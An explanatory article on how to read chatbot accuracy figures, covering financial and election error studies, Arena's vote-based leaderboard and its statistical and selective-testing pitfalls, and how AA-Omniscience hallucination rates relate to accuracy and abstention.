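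The choice of questions also affected Full Fact's results. In August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images. This time several models repeated misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published an article about the claim. Readers would get quite different impressions of how chatbots handle false claims depending on which of these pieces they read.

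Financial questions produced a much lower score, partly because the marking was strict. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports on a test in which the British company Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. The 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time on average. Their pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on the hardest questions.

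An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a question requires eight of these items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, its answer will pass 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). A 43% pass rate therefore does not necessarily mean that most of what the chatbot wrote was false.

The reasons for failure support this reading. Randall reports that 37.1% of failed answers were incomplete in a general way, and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules for about 1.3% of all answers. An omission can still be expensive, such as when an answer leaves out a tax return deadline. But a reader who sees "wrong 57% of the time" will probably imagine something worse than an answer with one item missing.

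Saturn sells AI to financial advisers, so it benefits if people distrust the free alternatives. That is a reason to want an outside check of its questions and marking, but not to dismiss the results. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so the benefit of a better model carried over to these questions too.

The same set of chatbot answers can yield very different error rates, depending on how serious a problem must be to count. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) presents a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed chatbots' answers about the news. Of 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem and 81% had some kind of problem, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*.

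### One subject, many error rates

Researchers tested chatbots on American elections several times before the November 2026 midterms, with widely varying results. In ISD's English test, 29% of the answers to ordinary voters' questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues think the 12% that were outdated or inaccurate could seriously mislead voters. Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3.

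The questions covered ten states, which the researchers chose partly because their rules had changed recently or were being disputed in court. They warn against treating the results as a national average. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through a developer connection with web search, so voters using the apps may have seen different answers.

Accuracy varied widely by state, with 7% of answers outdated or inaccurate in Georgia and 28% in Ohio. All the models made some of the same mistakes. Every model said, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written it wrongly, although a court had ended that rule in 2025. A voter who checked the answer with a second chatbot could easily have got the same mistake again.

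States United's *AI and Elections* gives a much lower error rate. In autumn 2025, the American organisation found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. Most of its questions were basic, such as how to register to vote and when the primary is, and the second round covered three states instead of six.

Part of the reason for the rate of zero is that, around February 2, Google began to answer many of the election questions with only a list of links, which contains no factual claim to get wrong. States United also counted omissions separately. When it asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9% of the lists were incomplete. Many of those answers might have failed by ISD's standard.

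Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections. When bias and poor choice of sources also counted, 90% of answers failed. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) says that Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, wanted the study to hold AI companies to account. Anthropic responded that it would like to review the underlying data.

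The figures can also change as they pass from one article to another. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, gives Forum AI's rate as almost 40%. It also cites an October study by a group called IFPG, which found errors in 5.1% of answers to all its voter questions but 13.9% of those about the practicalities of voting. For someone asking where to hand in a ballot, the relevant error rate was almost three times the overall one.

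Whether a chatbot mentions a particular fact can depend on how someone asks. Utah's mail ballots have a space for a four-digit identification number, but officials will still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked three broader questions about voting by mail, nine of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. A voter who didn't already know to ask about the rule would probably not have learned about it.

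## What do leaderboards built on public votes measure?

On a vote-based leaderboard, members of the public ask whatever they like, compare two anonymous answers and pick the one they prefer. Unlike a benchmark, such a leaderboard doesn't need someone to choose the questions and decide which answers are right. The best-known example is Arena, which university researchers in California launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later called LMArena. On November 22, 2026, its ranking of text chatbots covered 427 models and drew on 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026).

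### From votes to ratings

According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among voters, lists four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Visitors can ask follow-up questions before they vote.

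The site picks the two models. Arena's *FAQ* says that a vote doesn't count towards the ranking if the visitor chose the models or had already seen their names. This stops people from simply voting for a brand they trust. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from some ordinary single-model chats that it turns into contests between two randomly chosen models. It does this with 10% of such chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

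Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It assumes that the chance of one AI model beating another depends only on d, the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The number 400 is a convention from chess ratings, and it makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of ten to one. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the votes people cast most likely. Two models can therefore be compared even if they have never been matched against each other, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them.

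The formula gives these shares of decisive votes, meaning votes for either A or B:

| Lead in points | Leader's expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 30 | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

Gemini 4 Carbon led the November ranking with 1,527 points, 7 more than the model in second place. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502, so it should win about 46% of its decisive votes against the leader. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should win about 22% against the leader. Someone who sees only "first" and "eighth" in a headline will probably imagine a wider gap between those two models.

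### The same lead at any level of accuracy

A rating of 1,527 doesn't mean anything by itself. If Arena added 100 points to every model's rating, the formula would predict the same results. Voters can say that both answers are bad, but the ratings record only how models did against each other.

Suppose voters were perfect judges of truth. They would always choose the correct answer when only one was correct, and toss a coin when both were right or both were wrong. If model A answers a share a of the questions correctly and model B a share b, then A's share of the votes will be:

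½ + (a − b)/2

A model that is right 95% of the time would get 52.5% of the votes against one that is right 90% of the time, and so would a model that is right 55% of the time against one that is right 50% of the time. The lead would be about 17 rating points in both cases, although the models in the first pair are reliable and those in the second are wrong about half the time.

With these ideal voters, a 30-point lead would mean that one model was right about 9 percentage points more often than the other. Real voters also care about tone, clarity and completeness, and they miss errors, so nobody can convert a real lead into a difference in accuracy this way.

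### Can voters tell which answer is right?

Many people who vote on Arena are not experts on the question they asked. Goldman's warning about agreement applies to them. If they would have voted the same way had the answer been false, their votes are no evidence that it is true, however many there are.

But some voters already know the right answer or can test the one they get, for example by running the code a model has written. Voters also know what they meant by the question, which an outside expert has to guess.

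In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked 160 early contests between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. They asked graduate students to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them and to check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. Voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other 79% of the time for one of the weaker models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

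Much of the 73% to 83% agreement could come from a shared preference for GPT-4-Turbo, which voters chose in roughly four contests out of five and the students chose even more often. If we ignore ties, two judges who favoured it that strongly but otherwise voted independently would have agreed 67% to 75% of the time. The check is therefore good evidence that voters can identify the stronger of two very unequal models over many contests, but rather weak evidence that a single vote identifies the better answer.

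That may be enough for a ranking. If voters' mistakes are random, they pull every result towards 50% and shrink the gaps between models, but the order stays the same, and with millions of votes the mistakes mostly cancel out. More votes don't correct mistakes that consistently favour one style of answer.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a section of the site for chatbots that search the web, collecting 12,652 votes in seven weeks. To check that people weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the contests. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the user 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random voting. With so few contests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high 50s to the high 70s. This is agreement about which answer was preferable, so it doesn't show how often users voted for the correct one. Miroyan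 and colleagues say they don't treat the winning answer as the correct one.

Votes were a poor measure of whether an answer's citations supported its claims. Miroyan and colleagues used an AI model to check the cited web pages against the claims in about 800 conversations. Voters tended to favour answers with more supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.29 in the statistical model), but they favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.27), apparently because they liked to see sources but seldom opened them.

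In another experiment, Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model in the main Arena with and without web search, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well overall, but voters preferred the one with search on factual look-ups, where searching should help most. If search made no difference to voters on these questions, a gap at least this large would arise about once in 80 times (p = 0.012). This is some evidence that voters respond to better information, though one low p-value is less surprising because they tested several kinds of question. Answers based on a search also contain more exact names, dates and figures, which voters may like without checking them.

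In the harshest assessment, Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. In another, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

Both examples show that a false answer can win, but the 52% is hard to interpret. If every vote was for A or B, a 52% disagreement rate means the voters did no better than a coin toss, which doesn't fit the Search Arena result. If ties also counted, the 52% would reflect less badly on the voters. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who judged them. It also sells evaluation services that compete with Arena's.

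Arena has a commercial interest too. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) reports that investors invested $150 million in the company in January at a $1.7 billion valuation, and that it sells evaluations to AI developers. Some of these developers test unreleased models on the site, which creates a separate problem, selective testing.

### Whose preferences?

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In their data, 77% of the conversations were in English. Some of the voters' questions had no true answer. Even in Search Arena, where people came to look things up, Miroyan and colleagues classed only 19.3% of the prompts as simple factual look-ups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or creative writing. A model could gain many points by being pleasant to read on questions where accuracy hardly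 matters.

Different voters may also want different things. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 judgements from a similar site for scientific questions, where 102 researchers voted. The researchers preferred answers with fewer citations, as long as these came from a wider range of sources, and showed no reliable preference for longer answers. Search Arena's public voters had preferred longer answers and more citations. The two groups judged different questions and models, so expertise may not fully explain the difference.

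In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) argue that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals. They built a separate ranking for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. The correlation between a voter's own Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04, which is practically zero.

Much of that is probably noise. These voters asked an average of 59 different questions each, and the data covered 20 models, so each voter saw each model in only about six contests. When Gârbacea and colleagues used the Elo system from chess on the same votes, the average correlation rose to 0.43. The result depends too much on the method to show how far people's tastes really differ.

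### Adjusting for style

Arena's own researchers worried early on that some models were winning votes because of the style of their answers. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a method called style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four features of each answer to the Bradley–Terry calculation: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. In effect, each feature gets its own rating, so if long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation credits some of those wins to length instead of the model.

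Li and colleagues divide the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, because a gap of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) is proportionally larger between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are almost equally long and get a value of about 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where one is twice as long as the other, get about 0.33.

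Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena later adjusted for sentiment too, meaning how positive an answer sounds. In 2026 it also began correcting for two biases in the votes from converted chats. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model the person had been chatting with.

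*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, September 2026) is the most detailed study of style and votes. It analysed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The study measured formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, defined as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens. The full analysis used the 127,092 votes that had all these measurements, and took account of which model wrote each answer.

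Three features stood out. The figures below are for an answer that exceeds its rival by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary difference.

| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Result of an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |

These effects on a single vote are small, but ratings are often close together. On the 400-point scale, the effect of bold text is about 18 points. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved ten places or more. An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

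The link with bold text appeared in every subject they examined. It was largest for politics, law and health, though the smaller subjects have wide margins of error and the order could easily be different. The link was much weaker in longer conversations: bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, and 3.1% higher odds when they had asked at least two. People may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model, but those who chose to continue may also differ in other ways.

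### Misled by presentation, or good at spotting quality?

On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. This looks like a correction to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was better. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the adjusted ranking is the true one by comparing it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and doesn't use votes.

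For the 38 matched models, the rank correlation between the index and the unadjusted ranking was 0.717. Adjusting for formatting lowered it to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. Both drops could be due to chance, so the data don't show that adjustment makes the ranking worse, but they give no sign that it makes the ranking better. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508 were not among the matched models, so the test can't show whether their large moves were right.

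A correlation of about 0.72 is fairly strong. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that ranks above another among French voters has roughly a three in four chance of also ranking above it on the index. The chance is lower if their ratings are close. The index is built from benchmarks, so it shares their limits.

Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their results are associations and don't show why people vote as they do. Presentation may mislead voters. A neat, confident answer looks as if its author knows the subject, and voters who can't check the content may judge it by its appearance. The irrelevant citations in Search Arena and the cake pan example both fit this explanation.

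The other possibility is that good answers also tend to be better presented. A more capable model can organise its answer more clearly, and a full explanation takes more words than a partial one. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where showing the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If this is the main explanation, style control removes some of the evidence of quality, which would explain why it doesn't bring the ranking closer to the index. Zilinskas and colleagues found that highly rated models use more formatting, but we would expect that under either explanation.

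An experiment could separate them. Researchers would take one answer, make a plain version and a formatted version with exactly the same words, and show voters either both versions or a randomly chosen one alongside the same rival answer. If the formatted version won more often, the formatting must be the cause. If it didn't, the association in the Compar:IA data must come from something else about the answers that tend to be formatted. Length is harder to test because lengthening an answer means adding words, so the researchers would have to pad it with sentences that contribute nothing.

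Even a clear win for the formatted version wouldn't prove that voters were fooled. Headings and bold text can help a reader find the important part, and Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies in which such signals improved learning on average. To find out whether presentation hides errors, the experiment would also have to put a false figure into some of the answers and measure how often a well-presented false answer beats a plain correct one.

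In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji showed deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and AI judges. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Someone who needs the answer might be more careful than these judges, who were working through a prepared set of questions.

Arena and Compar:IA are well placed to run the full experiment, since they already assign models to visitors at random and could do the same with formatting. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they looked forward to running randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending one in 2026.

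## How far can the order at the top of a vote-based leaderboard be trusted?

Even if every vote reflected the quality of the answers, the order of the leading models could be wrong, because only a few points separate them. In Arena's ranking of November 22, 2026, the tenth model had 1,501 points, 26 fewer than the first and 6 fewer than the fifth. Chance can move a rating by that much, and so can how a company chooses which model to publish.

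### Picking the best of many tries

AI companies usually make several slightly different versions of a new model. Arena lets them enter versions under code names, collect votes and see the scores before choosing which one to release.

Suppose a company enters ten equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,450. Their measured ratings also depend on luck, such as which questions came up and who voted. If the standard deviation of that luck is 10 points, most of the variants will score between 1,440 and 1,460, but the best of the ten will score about 1,465 on average. If the company publishes only that score, it will overstate the variant's true rating by about 15 points on average.

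More tries bring a bigger gain, though each extra one adds less:

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Luck affects a model's score less as the model collects more votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts the standard deviation due to luck at about 347/√n points after n votes between evenly matched models. That is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

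### The case against Arena

Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves private variants out of the data it publishes, so the researchers looked for them by collecting about 5,800 contests from the site and asking the unnamed models who had trained them.

The replies pointed to 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that models can be wrong about who made them, and the three months in which they collected replies happened to include the period before a Meta launch. The counts are therefore better evidence that the practice existed than of which company did it most.

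Singh and colleagues entered the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that a company whose models appear in more contests sees more of the visitors' questions and can train on them. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Old questions are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

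To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues gave three versions of a small model the same amount of training, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of it. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model from Meta.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
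| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. GPT-4o, rather than human voters, judged the answers to ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users. The Arena data did not improve the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. For a lay user this may be the most important result in the paper, because the model became much better at winning comparisons without getting more MMLU questions right.

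Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

### Arena's reply

Arena objects most strongly to a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Arena says this result depends on how much the variants differed, which Singh and colleagues chose. A gain that large from ten variants does require their scores to vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

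The two sides are closer than these numbers suggest. An appendix to the revised paper treats equally good variants separately from variants that differ in quality. For 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, its formula gives 17.7 points, but the formula is an approximation that overestimates. An exact calculation with the same assumptions gives about 14, not far from Arena's 11.

If the variants really differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, testing 50 of them gains a company about 56 points, according to the appendix. Only about 4 of those points are rating error due to luck, and the rest come from finding a variant that voters do like better. Arena similarly argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That seems right for someone who only wants to know how much voters like the released model, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a company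 with many entries has an advantage over a company with one.

Arena also says the bias fades as new votes arrive. Suppose the best of 27 equally good variants is rated 20 points too high after 1,200 votes. If the company releases it and Arena adds 3,600 fresh votes, the early votes make up only a quarter of the total and the excess falls to about 5 points. The rating is least trustworthy in the first days after a launch, when most people read about it.

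Arena points out that the margins of error for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B were about 27 and 20 points. With margins that wide, identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a third of the time. Arena is right that the experiment found ordinary noise, but a company can gain from that noise alone by picking its best score.

Arena objects that the 112% figure comes from a fixed test with an AI judge, which doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues chose that test, ArenaHard, because its results closely track Arena's rankings. But that correlation was measured on existing models and could weaken once developers train for the test.

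The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that it published its testing rules in March 2024, that any developer can enter as many variants as Arena has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025. It also puts the share of open models at 40.9%, compared with 8.8% in the paper. Most of that gap exists because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%.

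Arena announced preliminary plans to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark the models it had retired. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Arena did not adopt the most important recommendation, which was to publish the score of every variant.

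Later versions of *The Leaderboard Illusion* move closer to Arena's position. The appendix acknowledges that the bias disappears with enough votes if the variants are equally good. It also describes the disputed simulation as giving 50 points for 20 variants, which implies a much smaller spread, although the main text still says 100 points for ten. The abstract of the version accepted at the NeurIPS conference says that the 112% gain was on ArenaHard, but it still maintains that choosing the best score biases the ranking and calls the private testing undisclosed. It is unknown how much real variants differ, but the unpublished scores could show this.

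### When the ranked model is not the released one

Trusting a model's rank assumes that the company releases the variant it tested. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. People who tried the released model were confused, because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version, optimised for conversation.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast that the released version had no such tuning, "so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

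More votes would not have corrected this mistake. They would only have made the conversational version's score more precise, while the public used the other version. This failed the condition that the system with the record must be the system in use, and a lay user reading the ranking had no way to notice.

Effort settings can cause a milder version of the same problem, as they can with benchmarks. The November ranking lists Gemini 4 Carbon at "High" and Claude Fable 5.2 at "Max", but a reader may use different settings.

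### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the fewest votes they could remove from a leaderboard to change its leader. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

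Huang and colleagues used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ratings exactly. Both removed votes were defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview by much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The rating formula gives a strong model a very high chance of winning such contests, so a defeat lowers its rating more than usual. According to *Study*, an MIT News article from the researchers' university, many influential votes looked like user errors, in which someone had chosen the clearly worse answer.

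This is a worst-case test, and a result like this mainly shows that two models are nearly tied. If two models have met in 1,000 contests, none of them tied, and the score is 501 to 499, removing three of the leader's wins puts the other model ahead. If the score is 640 to 360, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points, reversing the order means removing 281 wins. Huang and colleagues also found in the real data that the order was easier to reverse when the ratings were closer.

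In a comparison from basketball, Huang and colleagues could change the top-ranked team by removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games. That is a good reason not to argue over which of two great teams was better, but it doesn't mean that a great team is no better than a bad one.

The top ranking was much harder to change on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges. Changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. MIT News reports 83 of 2,575, about 3%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the careful questions probably explain the difference. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because with an AI judge, changing the leader still required removing 40 of 2,400 judgements, or 1.7%. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top two may have been further apart.

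Near-ties also make a ranking easier to manipulate. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that adding a few hundred planted votes to 1.7 million real ones could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena is free for visitors. The Chinese news report *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026) says that Arena has sold a service called AI Evaluations to AI developers and other businesses since September 2025. The service uses visitors' feedback to give customers a detailed analysis of how models perform. By June 2026 it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

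Investors provide the rest of the money. After the January funding round, Arena raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round.

Arena therefore ranks models made by its own customers. The wish to keep them happy could make it reluctant to restrict private testing, but it also has a reason to keep the ranking honest, because developers would have little use for a leaderboard nobody believed. Singh and colleagues, who wrote before the paid service began, complained of preferential treatment but did not accuse Arena of selling places.

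### First place, tenth place and a wide gap

Arena prints each rating with a margin of error and the range of places the model could plausibly hold. In one version of the table, the leader had 1,526 points, give or take 10, and a plausible range of first to third. The second model had 1,522 points, give or take 5. If chance were the only source of error, there would be about a three in four probability that the leader was really ahead of the second model.

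Those margins don't account for the boost a score gets when it is the best of many versions tested. If the November leader's 1,527 points included 20 points gained by choosing the best of 27 versions, its true rating would be 1,507, level with fifth place. There is no evidence that it did, but readers can't rule it out. The lead also depends on the subject. In Arena's ranking for software and IT questions, the same model led by just 1 point. First place is good evidence that a model is among those voters like best, but not that it is better than the next few.

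The tenth model in the table with margins could plausibly have been anywhere from 4th to 21st. In November the tenth model was only 1 point behind the eighth, and each would win about 46% of its decisive votes against the leader. A lay user who picks the tenth model because it is cheaper, or because it did better on a test closer to their own questions, loses very little.

A wide gap is much more informative. A model with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of decisive votes, and neither a 10-point margin of error nor a 20-point selection effect could reverse that order. The comparison is weaker if one of the models is old. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models rarely appeared in contests any more, so their ratings rest on questions people asked in the past.

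Even between two current models, a wide rating gap is better evidence of which one voters prefer than of which one is more accurate. In the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, the model's win rate rose by the equivalent of about 200 rating points, but its MMLU score did not improve. The effect on human voters could well be smaller, and most wide gaps probably reflect a more capable model. But finding out how often that model makes false statements requires a test that counts them.

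## What does a published hallucination rate tell you?

Companies that test AI models for false statements usually report a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This means that Astra gave false answers to 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were false. Only one other model, Claude Fable 5.2, got more questions right on the same test. Other tests calculate the rate as a share of something else, so two published rates may measure different things.

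### Wrong answers among the failures

Astra's 59% comes from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. An AI system wrote the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, and are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answers. The model has no web search or other tools, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

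Another AI model compares each reply with the answer key. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the main figures are:

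- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. A reader also needs the model's accuracy to work out how often its answers are wrong overall.

Suppose Model A answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 80%, while Model B answers 36 correctly and has a rate of 48%. Of the 60 questions Model A didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 80%, or 48. Of the 64 Model B didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 48%, or about 31. If no answers were partially correct, the remaining replies were abstentions, in which the model declined to answer or said it didn't know.

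| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Abstentions | 12 | 33 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 48% |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 45% | 54% |

A lay user would probably be better off with Model B, even though Model A has the higher accuracy, because Model B gives 17 fewer wrong answers and only 4 fewer correct ones. Model A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good (4/17 ≈ 0.24).

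Two models with similar accuracy in 2025 had very different hallucination rates. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude's net score of 4.8 was the best of the 36 models tested, and only two others scored above zero.

The rate can get worse when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to 10 of the questions it had declined, it would have 46 correct answers, 31 wrong ones and 23 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 48% to 57% (31/54), although it made no new mistakes.

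These figures also depend on how hard the questions are. A model that knew the answers to 99 of 100 easy questions, and had a hallucination rate of 80% on the rest, would average less than one wrong answer per 100 questions. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold for questions of a different difficulty. The subject matters too. Models from three different companies led in the six broad fields, so the best overall model may not be the best for a legal question.

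### How a tiny model can score 1%

A model can get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. If it declines 98 of 100 questions, gets one right and gets one wrong, its rate is 1/99, or about 1%, even though half of the answers it gave are wrong.

Something close to this happened with MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On the original version of the test, it had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it declined the vast majority of questions and had a net score of −1. The 1% rate and the net score together imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. Some other models of its size guessed much more and had net scores as low as −89, so declining was an improvement, but someone who wanted answers would have got hardly any from it.

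Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the slightly larger MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the full set right. Its hallucination rate was 22%, far below GPT-6.2 Astra's. But that rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it didn't get right, including those it skipped. For every 100 questions, there were 92 it didn't get right, and 22% of 92 is about 20 wrong answers. It attempted only 29, so roughly 70% of its attempts were wrong.

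The net score penalises wrong answers but doesn't fully solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 37. The most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

### The best results in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis did not list Argon among the three best net scores, the lowest of which was 46, so Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

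The share of wrong answers behind two other results can be calculated from their published figures. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and the best net score, 54, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

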